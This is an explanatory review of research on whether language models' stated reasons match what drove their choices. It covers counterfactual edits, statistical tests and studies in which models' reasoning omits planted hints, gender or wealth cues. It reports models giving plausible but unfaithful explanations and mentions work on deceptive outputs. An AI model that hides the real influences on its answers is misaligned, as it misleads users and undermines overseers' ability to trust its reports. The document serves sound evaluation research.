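# Do AI models' explanations of their choices match how the choices were made?

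## What does it mean for a stated reason to be the real one?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and people now use them to make choices, such as which article to read, which product to buy, or which of two job applicants looks stronger. When asked why it made a choice, a model nearly always gives a reason, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the choice. Computer scientists who study whether it did call the topic faithfulness. Psychologists had been asking much the same question about people for decades before that.

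Suppose someone gives an assistant five articles on back pain and asks for the best one. The assistant recommends the third, which carries the name of a famous newspaper, "because it is the most thorough". The person then replaces the newspaper's name with that of an obscure website, changes nothing else, and asks again. The third article is as thorough as before, but the assistant now recommends the fifth. Thoroughness may well have influenced the first choice, but the publisher's name seems to have influenced it too, and the explanation did not mention it.

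### How a model chooses and explains

A language model uses the text so far to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then selects a token, either by taking the highest score or by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This process produces both the choice "article three" and the explanation "because it is the most thorough". The system keeps no log of its reasons that it could look up later. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model's explanations of its own outputs are unlikely to reflect real introspection, because they come from the same process as the answer and have no access to information about that process. That may be too strong, because the computation behind each new token can draw on intermediate results from earlier ones, and it takes experiments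 to determine how much a model can report about its own criteria. Still, it is safest to start by assuming that an explanation is more generated text.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a guessing game in which a user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". A few turns later, the user asks which number it chose. If the game is run many times with random sampling switched on only for the final answer, every run reaches the question in the same state, yet the answer may be 7 in one run and 3 in another. So the model had not settled on a particular number beforehand. Similarly, the reason a model gives for a choice may not have existed before the user asked for it. By the time the user asks "why that one?", the choice is part of the text the model is continuing, and the model may be constructing a rationale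 to fit it, which is usually called post-hoc rationalization.

It therefore matters when a model writes its reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. That text becomes part of the input to the choice and so can influence it, though the model may have been going to give the same answer anyway. In other cases, the model gives its choice and its reasons in a single reply. If the choice comes first, the words after it cannot have caused it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can also change the decision, so the choice a user gets with reasons attached may not be the one the model would have made without them. Reasons given later, in answer to a follow-up question, are the most prone to rationalization, because the conversation already contains everything the model needs to construct a plausible story.

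In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini, Google's model, for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. Gemini described six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and reported that in the last one it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Human writers do describe their work this way, and a model trained on many such descriptions can produce another. Comșa and Shanahan propose that a self-report should count as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause the report. They include the causal condition because an account copied from human habits might be correct by luck.

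### Faithful and convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the field its standard account of the difference between plausible and faithful explanations, taking both terms from earlier work. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it matches the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought many researchers were confusing the two. They worried about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. This could be worse than no explanation, because the judge would take it for the program's actual reasoning and act on it.

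A careful reader can't tell whether a stated reason is the real one just by reading it. That would require knowing how the model reached its decision, and a reader who knew that would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when people rate an explanation, they are rating its plausibility.

A stated reason can also be useful without being the real one. They imagine a system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. When its answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though none of the highlights reflected how the system worked.

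Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find a counterexample. They asked for measures of degree, which might be high for one kind of task and low for another.

To measure the degree of match, one needs a definition of the thing to be matched. A feature of the input is a causal factor in a choice if changing that feature, with everything else held fixed, changes the choice or its probability. For the publisher's name, the size of the effect is

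P(third article chosen | famous name) − P(third article chosen | obscure name).

Probabilities are needed because the choice involves a random draw, so a single switch from the third article to the fifth could be chance. If the assistant picks the third article in 80 of 100 runs under the famous name and in 50 of 100 under the obscure one, the famous name raises the probability of that choice by about thirty percentage points for this set of articles. Holding everything else fixed is hard, and it takes up much of the work of designing such tests.

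### Three ways to get a reason wrong

With that definition in hand, it is possible to say how a stated reason can fail.

An explanation can leave out a factor that mattered, as the assistant's left out the publisher's name. Such an omission is hard to spot from the text alone because the reasons the explanation does include may all be real.

An explanation can name a factor that did not affect the choice. Suppose the experimenter cuts the third article to half its length but keeps the famous name on it, and the assistant recommends it as often as before, still citing its thoroughness. Then the article's thoroughness did not affect the assistant's choice.

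An explanation can also name the right factors but misstate their importance. For example, a model might say it chose an option "mainly for its thoroughness, and partly for its reputable source" when the source influenced the choice more. Freedman and Toni (2026) found something close to this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had language models choose between pairs of profiles described by graded attributes, then fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate which attribute had driven each one. The statistical model predicted new choices well, so the choices were systematic. But the attribute that a language model named as most important only partly agreed with the attribute that best explained its choice.

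A model can fail in any of these ways without intending to deceive. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that prints two sentences, one on whether it will trade on insider information and one on whether it will admit this to the user, and decides each by tossing a coin. A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and hide it from the user. This looks like a plan to deceive, but the machine has no plan. An explanation that leaves out the publisher's name could also arise without intent. People seldom write "I recommend this one because I had heard of the newspaper", so a model trained on what people write may be unlikely to produce that sentence. The omission misleads the user whether or not it was intended. Shkolnikov argues that showing deceit would require evidence that the model favours the false report because of what it gains by misleading someone.

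### The human precedent

People also give reasons for their choices that aren't the real ones. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Posing as consumer researchers in a store, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. None of them mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually all denied it when asked whether position might have had an effect. In a companion study, 378 people choosing among four different nightgowns also tended to favor those further to the right. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people through the smell of the garments.

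They also documented the opposite error. In one study, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with and some without a passage about the messiness of a baby's crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. The students who had not read the passage were shown it afterwards and asked what effect it would have had. They predicted nearly the same effect that the others reported, so the others' reports probably did not come from their experience of reading it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain themselves by consulting general theories about what causes what. Such explanations are right when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

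A plausible reason is often correct, because ordinary choices often have ordinary causes. But it is wrong when the cause is something nobody would offer as a reason, such as an item's position in a row, and those are the cases in which a user would most like to know the real cause.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, went further and got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of suspicion, the figure was no more than 26%. Independent raters found the explanations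 of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. For example, a participant who had chosen a blonde woman might explain that he liked her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Both findings have drawn serious criticism. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people usually inspect a row from left to right. If they compare each pair of stockings with the previous one and prefer the newer pair unless it seems worse, they will choose the pair on the far right, and "quality" will be an honest description of the rule they followed. Newell and Shanks liken calling position an unconscious influence to saying that a woman who saw four apartments from Monday to Thursday and took the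 last was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper object of introspection.

The objection also applies to the assistant. The famous name may have raised the model's estimate of the article's thoroughness, and that estimate may have determined the choice. If so, "Because it is the most thorough" would be true but incomplete. The name would still be a causal factor under the counterfactual definition, and anyone who wants to know what would change the recommendation would need to know about it.

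Choice blindness may be partly a reluctance to report the swap. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) measured pupil size in two experiments with 64 participants and found that pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported a swap. In another replication, *A first person access*, participants detected 80% of the swaps when an interviewer had first guided them through a description of their choice.

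In some settings, people know their criteria fairly well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the stated weights and those estimated from the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Decision scientists who were shown the design for homes predicted a correlation of 0.44, but the actual correlations were 0.80 and 0.86. Participants also estimated their weights more accurately than outside observers who had seen all their choices and could earn a bonus for accuracy, so general theories about how people choose cannot account for all of what participants knew.

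The human studies show that a fluent, confident and detailed reason can come from something other than what caused the choice, but they do not show that language models produce such reasons in the same way or as often. Models learned to explain themselves from human writing, so their explanations would resemble ours however they made their choices.

People and language models responded differently to the same manipulation in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Wu had 50 people choose the better of two chatbot replies, then showed them the rejected reply as their own choice. They missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models had an advantage over people because their earlier answer and reasoning were still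 in the text in front of them. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every false statement.

A more important difference between models and people for research is that an experimenter can restore a model's exact input, change only the publisher's name, and run the choice again several hundred times. Nisbett and Wilson could not repeat a shopper's choice this way because the shopper would remember the stockings. They could therefore show that the stockings' position influenced shoppers as a group, but not that it decided any one shopper's choice.

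## How can a stated reason be tested?

An experimenter who can restore a model's exact input can test a stated reason in several ways. They can change a single factor, or remove the factor cited as decisive, and see whether the choice changes. With enough choices, they can also estimate how much weight each factor carries, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's next choice. These tests measure slightly different things, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

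### Changing one factor

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested small language models that they had trained to answer questions and explain the answers. In one task, the model read a description of a scene and judged whether a second sentence followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The scene was a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the second sentence was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which is reasonable. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention "blue", the word that had changed the answer.

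To find such words, the researchers trained another model to propose insertions and also tried random adjectives and adverbs. For as many as 37% to 59% of test items, depending on the dataset, they found an insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. They stress that this isn't an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the search was looking for failures and the result depends on how good the search is. They also concede that an inserted word may work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text. They think the explanation should still mention the word, since inserting it changed the answer.

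In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published the same year, Turpin, Michael and colleagues put hints in prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. If removing the hint changes the model's answer, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

Either version of the test can show that an explanation left out a factor that mattered. Passing the test shows only that the explanation was right about the factor the experimenter chose to change.

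### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter prepares 1,000 lists of search results, each for a different question, and makes two versions of every list. The versions differ only in the publisher's label on one article. Label A is a famous newspaper and label B is an obscure website. The model picks one article from each version and explains its pick. The results for the labelled article might look like this:

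| | Picked under label B | Not picked under label B |
|---|---|---|
| **Picked under label A** | 240 | 120 |
| **Not picked under label A** | 60 | 580 |

The model picks the article 360 times under label A and 300 times under label B, so the famous name raises its chances by 6 percentage points on average. The outcome changed in 180 pairs, 120 in favour of A and 60 in favour of B, and the difference between those two counts accounts for the entire net effect.

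If the label had no effect, each changed pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the split should be close to 90 and 90. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, measures how far the split is from even:

(120 − 60)² / (120 + 60) = 3,600 / 180 = 20.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 20 or more about eight times in a million. The formula doesn't use the 820 unchanged pairs. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for influences that models fail to mention, and uses the same test on pairs of accept-or-reject decisions.

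The experimenter then reads the explanation from the one run in each changed pair where the model picked the article. If 27 of the 180 explanations name the publisher as a reason, the mention rate is 27/180, or 15%. This figure also excludes the unchanged pairs, because the label may have made no difference there, in which case leaving it out of the explanation is not a fault. A score that counts every pair can look excellent simply because few choices changed. For that reason, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports both the mention rate among changed cases and the number of changed cases.

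Neither McNemar's statistic nor the mention rate shows how many of the 180 changes the label caused. A model that draws its words at random will sometimes pick differently from the same list, so the experimenter should also run each list twice with no edit. Suppose the outcome changes in 120 of these 1,000 unedited pairs, about 60 in each direction. Then the label accounts for only about 60 of the 180 changes, and the other 120 would have happened anyway. If all 27 mentions fell among the 60, the mention rate would be 45%. If only 5 of the unedited pairs change, the label caused nearly all of the 180 changes, including dozens in which the obscure name helped, and the mention rate remains 15%, although McNemar's statistic is 20 in both cases.

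Repeating each version many times is better still, because it gives a probability for each list. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 responses to every prompt. In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. They counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was 15 points or less. That standard is sensible for explaining a single response, but it would miss a steady 6-point bias across thousands of responses.

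Even when runs are repeated, a changed answer may not show that the edited detail mattered in particular, because a model may react to almost any edit. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, but paraphrasing a sentence without changing its meaning changed 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The first figure therefore does not by itself show gender bias. The researchers also re-examined a study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. When they used harmless edits as the baseline, only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant.

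They say the problem is that no edit to a text changes just one thing. A gender swap also changes word frequencies and sentence patterns, and a famous newspaper's name may differ from an obscure website's in length as well as reputation. They recommend comparing the effect of the targeted edit with that of a paraphrase that changes about as many words. This stricter test can still detect a real effect. When they applied it to models guessing people's occupations from short biographies, they still found a clear gender bias. They also advise comparing the model's probabilities where they are available, since a fall from 95% to 85% is a real change even when the answer stays the same.

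### Removing the reason

The experimenter can also start from the explanation and test what it names. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, did this with the open models Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. They had a model classify a text, such as a film review as positive or negative, and asked it to list the words without which nobody could classify the text. They then blacked out those words and gave the text to the model in a new session, where it could also answer "unknown". If the model still classified the text, the listed words had not been decisive.

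In another version, the model edited the text to reverse its own decision. Llama 2 had rejected a biology graduate for a senior software job. When asked for a small change to the résumé that would lead it to accept the candidate, it replaced the biology degree with a computer science degree, and it accepted the edited résumé in a new session. The new session is essential because in the old one the model might accept the résumé only because the user had just asked for an edit that would lead to acceptance.

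The results varied with the model, the task and the form of the explanation. For film reviews, Llama 2 did best at editing the text to reverse the verdict, Mistral at listing the important words, and Falcon 40B at redacting those words. Madsen and his colleagues concluded that users should not trust self-explanations in general. They also noted that a failed check is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. These models are now several generations old, but Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reported a similar weakness in 2025 in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They tested whether models' own edits changed the outcome and changed no more of the text than necessary. The edits typically reversed the answer, but the models could not reliably meet both conditions.

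In a more recent study, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), researchers at Stanford and elsewhere had language models judge whether patients were eligible for clinical trials. They then altered each case so that the conditions a model had given as decisive no longer held, and asked again. If those conditions had decided the outcome, the decision should have reversed. The researchers found that the models' rationales were unfaithful to their decisions. A rejection can stand after such a change because the patient also fails a requirement that the explanation left out. The explanation is then incomplete rather than false, but a patient who acted on it would still be turned away.

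Removing a stated reason tests whether it was necessary for the choice, and keeping it while removing everything else tests whether it was sufficient. A reason can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a lender rejects anyone with a low income or heavy debts, an applicant who has both will still be rejected after fixing only one. Low income is therefore a sufficient reason for the rejection, but not a necessary one.

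Atanasova and colleagues tested whether the reasons in a model's explanation were enough to produce the same answer by building a new input from only those reasons. On a task that asked which of two sentences violated common sense, the model gave a different answer for up to 40% of explanations.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Each model matched a client, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three features that had influenced its choice most. To measure necessity, the researchers replaced one feature with a very different value, asked three more times, and recorded how often the choice changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept that feature, marked the other 17 as unknown, and recorded how often the choice stayed the same. The models' rankings of their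 three features correlated only weakly with either score, at about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 57.6% of responses, a feature the model had not named scored higher on necessity than one it had.

On a second task, rating how risky a prompt was, that figure was only 25.8%. Some of the difference may come from the number of features left out. An advisor explanation leaves 15 features unnamed, and the researchers compared the highest-scoring of these with the lowest-scoring of the three it named. Each score came from three runs, and with that many candidates, one is likely to score high by luck. The risky prompts contained only three or four risk features, so there was little to omit. Advisor explanations were also more accurate across clients than 57.6% suggests. The features that models named most often were mostly those that altered the most choices when changed, with a correlation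 of 0.90. The explanations were much less accurate about which features had mattered for a particular client.

### Weights estimated from many choices

Both methods above test one choice at a time, and neither easily shows whether an explanation names the right factors but ranks their importance wrongly. To check the ranking, experimenters build options from known attributes, vary those attributes systematically, and use many choices to estimate how much each attribute affects the decision.

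Freedman and Toni worked this way in their study of paired profiles. Each option had four attributes, each at a low, medium or high level. Drugs, for example, varied in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. No option was better on everything, so every choice involved a trade-off. The researchers used 400 pairs of options, showed each in four arrangements to balance out order, and asked three times about each arrangement. They then fitted a logistic regression,

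log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where p is the probability that the model picks option A, each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on an attribute (negative if B is better), and each β is the revealed weight of that attribute. The product βd is the attribute's contribution to a particular choice.

A factor's weight is easy to confuse with its contribution to a particular choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety contributes 1.6 (0.8 × 2). Safety contributed more to this choice, although efficacy matters more to the model in general. A model that gives efficacy as its main reason is therefore wrong about this choice, even though it is right about its general priorities.

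On new pairs, the regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute that a model named matched the regression's largest contributor only 61.0% of the time. The second figure depends on the accuracy of the regression, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. If a model weighs safety more heavily when efficacy is low, a formula that just adds the contributions will sometimes pick the wrong attribute, and a correct explanation can then count as a mismatch. Freedman and Toni got the same broad pattern with other statistical models, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

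Attributes are harder to measure outside the laboratory. Freedman and Toni wrote "high" or "low" into the prompt, but a real article has no such label for its thoroughness. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual responses. Stated priorities and ratings were almost unrelated on average when the researchers measured the valued attributes through properties of the text chosen to represent them, but positively related when they used other participants' perceptions of the responses. An apparent gap between stated and revealed weights can therefore result from how the attributes are measured.

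Asking the model directly for its probabilities would take much less work, but *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports that the stated choice probabilities differed from those implied by the model's actual choices.

### Predicting other choices

If an explanation reveals a model's criteria, it should help a reader guess what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient, the judgement and a similar patient, and guesses how the first model will judge the similar patient. It then guesses again after also seeing the explanation. The faithfulness score depends on how much the explanation improves the guesses, relative to how much they could have improved.

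This test doesn't require a list of suspected factors. An explanation can also score better by describing how factors combine, which a test that changes one factor at a time is likely to miss. Mayne, Kang and colleagues give another reason to prefer it to tests that use planted hints. As models improve, the hints stop swaying them, so those tests have less and less to measure.

The drawback is that predictions also depend on knowledge outside the explanation. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea and gives a comparison of their weights as its reason. The predictor must then guess whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. It may understand the reasoning and still guess wrong because it doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Keeping the second question similar to the first reduces this problem. A good score shows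 that the explanation as a whole carried useful information, but not that every reason in it was real.

### Objections and replies

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Most of these tests change the input and compare the outputs. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently between runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. It may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Models have still assigned a sentiment to texts after researchers removed every word that expressed one.

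The first two complaints are fair criticisms of any verdict based on a single run, and they apply to many published verdicts. Repeating the runs and making harmless edits for comparison solves most of the problem, though it takes more computing. Setting the model's randomness to zero is not enough, because *From Model Choice to Model Belief* found that results still varied between runs at that setting. I think the complaint about training knowledge counts in favour of the tests.

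Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that if a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer when those words are removed, the explanation was wrong about those words.

They also worry that edited inputs look unnatural and provoke odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues cite an earlier editing method that produced medically inconsistent patients when applied to breast cancer records. They took their own comparison cases from real records that differed in at most two features. Pawar and colleagues compared two kinds of edit on two models. Replacing the client feature that the model ranked highest with a contrasting value changed the choice 61.5% of the time, and blanking it out changed the choice 53.1% of the time. The size of an effect therefore depends on the edit, but under both methods the features that the models ranked higher had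 larger effects. Swapping the publisher's name on an article is among the more natural edits, since good and bad articles both appear under many different names.

Asking for an explanation can change the choice, but if both versions of the list include the same request, the request can't be what caused a difference between the results. The finding then applies only to choices made with an explanation. To learn about choices made without one, an experimenter has to run both lists again without the request.

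An explanation can also mention a factor that didn't affect the decision. A model that listed every feature of every article would have a mention rate of 100%, but its explanations wouldn't show which features affected its decisions. One remedy is to record for every pair whether the edit changed the decision and whether the explanation mentioned the edited feature, and then correlate the two. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adopts this method from earlier work. In the worked example, 15% of the explanations in changed pairs named the publisher. If 15% of those in the 820 unchanged pairs did too, the correlation is zero, and a mention is no evidence that the publisher affected the decision. If only 8 of the 820 did, the correlation is about 0.29, and a mention is some evidence of an effect, even though most explanations in changed pairs still left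 the publisher out.

Tests aimed at chosen factors miss all the others. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, tried to avoid this problem by testing whether a free-text explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the output. The model answers a question and explains its answer, then writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation. It answers those too, and the researchers compare these answers with the original. If the answers differ, something outside the explanation influenced them. The researchers don't need to guess beforehand what that factor might be.

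They found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did little better. Where a targeted test was possible, the two methods agreed. They also proved that whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which inputs are considered, unless the explanation itself determines the output. For example, "Because it is the most thorough" may be sufficient in a collection where every thorough article comes from a famous newspaper, but may stop being sufficient once some thorough articles from obscure websites are added. Letting the model write the alternatives is a reasonable way to choose the inputs, but the score then depends on what the model generates, which may not resemble what users give it.

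Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that such tests measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and do not examine the process inside the model. This is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude from them about how a model reasons. It matters less to a user who wants to know whether the publisher's name would change the recommendation, because that is a question about the model's behaviour.

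The tests can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined three published measures, including one of necessity and one of sufficiency, and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, this doesn't make one measure right and the others wrong, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims or which comparisons are relevant to that claim. Both depend on how the explanation will be used. For example, American lending law requires a creditor to give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection. Even there, they found that the law and its purposes justified some of the choices in a bank's proposed procedure but left others open.

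## Do models name the factors that change their answers and decisions?

Models often don't name the factors that change their answers. Researchers first showed this by deliberately adding such factors to prompts. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models hard reasoning tasks. In some, the answers to the worked examples followed a positional pattern, and in others an authority endorsed one of the answers. These features influenced the models' answers, but their step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

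Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their main results. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that named it. Both models date from early 2025, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

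Young gave the same types of hint to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, presented, for example, as a Stanford professor's belief, the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, or part of a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size was a weak predictor of it.

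DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition clearly affects the rate. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% according to the judge but 97.3% under a second method that relied mainly on keywords. A keyword search can't separate reasoning that only repeats the professor's opinion from reasoning that treats it as grounds for the answer. The rate also depends on the type of hint. The judge's rate was 79.4% for the stolen answer key but only 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. A model's mention rate for one planted hint is therefore a poor guide to its rate for another, and an even poorer guide to its rate for a factor that nobody planted, such as a publisher's name.

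Most users read the final answer and skip the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint, but it may also be missing because short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Counting keywords can't separate the two explanations.

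### Comparing effects with mentions

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the ordinary details of a question instead of planted hints. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 compares two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A is a 54-year-old man who is highly intelligent and compassionate, and candidate B is a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people and solves problems well. Over 100 runs, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model preferred candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time.

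The explanations mentioned traits or skills in more than 80% of runs and age in more than 60%, but never mentioned gender. When the younger candidate was the woman, one explanation noted that only she had problem-solving skills. When the older candidate was the woman, another said that her age and experience might give her an advantage. Either argument would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version of the question.

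To measure this gap across many questions, Matton and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o, list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages or genders. GPT-4o then rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers to the edited and original questions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

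effect = average over edits of Σ p′(y) · ln( p′(y) / p(y) ),

where p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the edit. The effect is zero if the edit changes nothing. For the gender swap in the nursing example, it is

0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42.

The researchers also recorded how often the explanations implied that each concept had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects. A score of 1 means that the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means that they tend to mention less influential concepts more often.

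They collected 50 responses to each version of a question, which gives only a noisy estimate of a concept's effect. To reduce the noise, they fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model, which uses data from all the questions to estimate each effect. It assumes that concepts in the same category, such as social identity, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though the direction may differ. For example, gender might favour candidate A in one question and candidate B in the next. The model pulls estimates for unusual concepts towards the average for their category, so it may understate the effect of a detail that mattered a great deal in only one question.

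Matton and colleagues first applied the method to 30 questions from a test of social bias. In each question, the model must choose between two people without enough information to do so. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The uncertainty intervals overlap heavily (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking is weak evidence that the older model explained itself better.

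In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the models were asked which man is generally incompetent. All three models nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models frequently picked the man who had asked for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had evidently contributed to their refusal to choose, probably because developers train models to avoid answers that could be offensive. GPT-4o never mentioned wealth in its explanations, although wealth had an effect of 0.64 on its answers. It mentioned the men's tasks in every explanation, although their effect was only 0.03.

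This omission hides a safety measure that few people would object to. GPT-3.5 more often hid a social bias, although it had the highest score. It scored 0.72 on the bake sale question while hardly ever mentioning wealth, because the men's tasks also had a large effect and it always mentioned those. A correlation measures how well mentions track effects overall, so it can be high even when the explanations omit the factor a user would most want to know about.

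Scores were lower on 30 medical exam questions that described a patient: 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For these questions, the researchers only removed facts, because it is hard to judge what a slight change to a clinical value would mean. One patient was a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food and fluids. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10).

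GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in the edits, and the method can fail when concepts are correlated, as symptoms often are. The interval for this question runs from −0.75 to 0.22, so its score is weak evidence by itself. Still, the medical results suggest that explanations omit details that affected the answers and cite details that had little effect on them.

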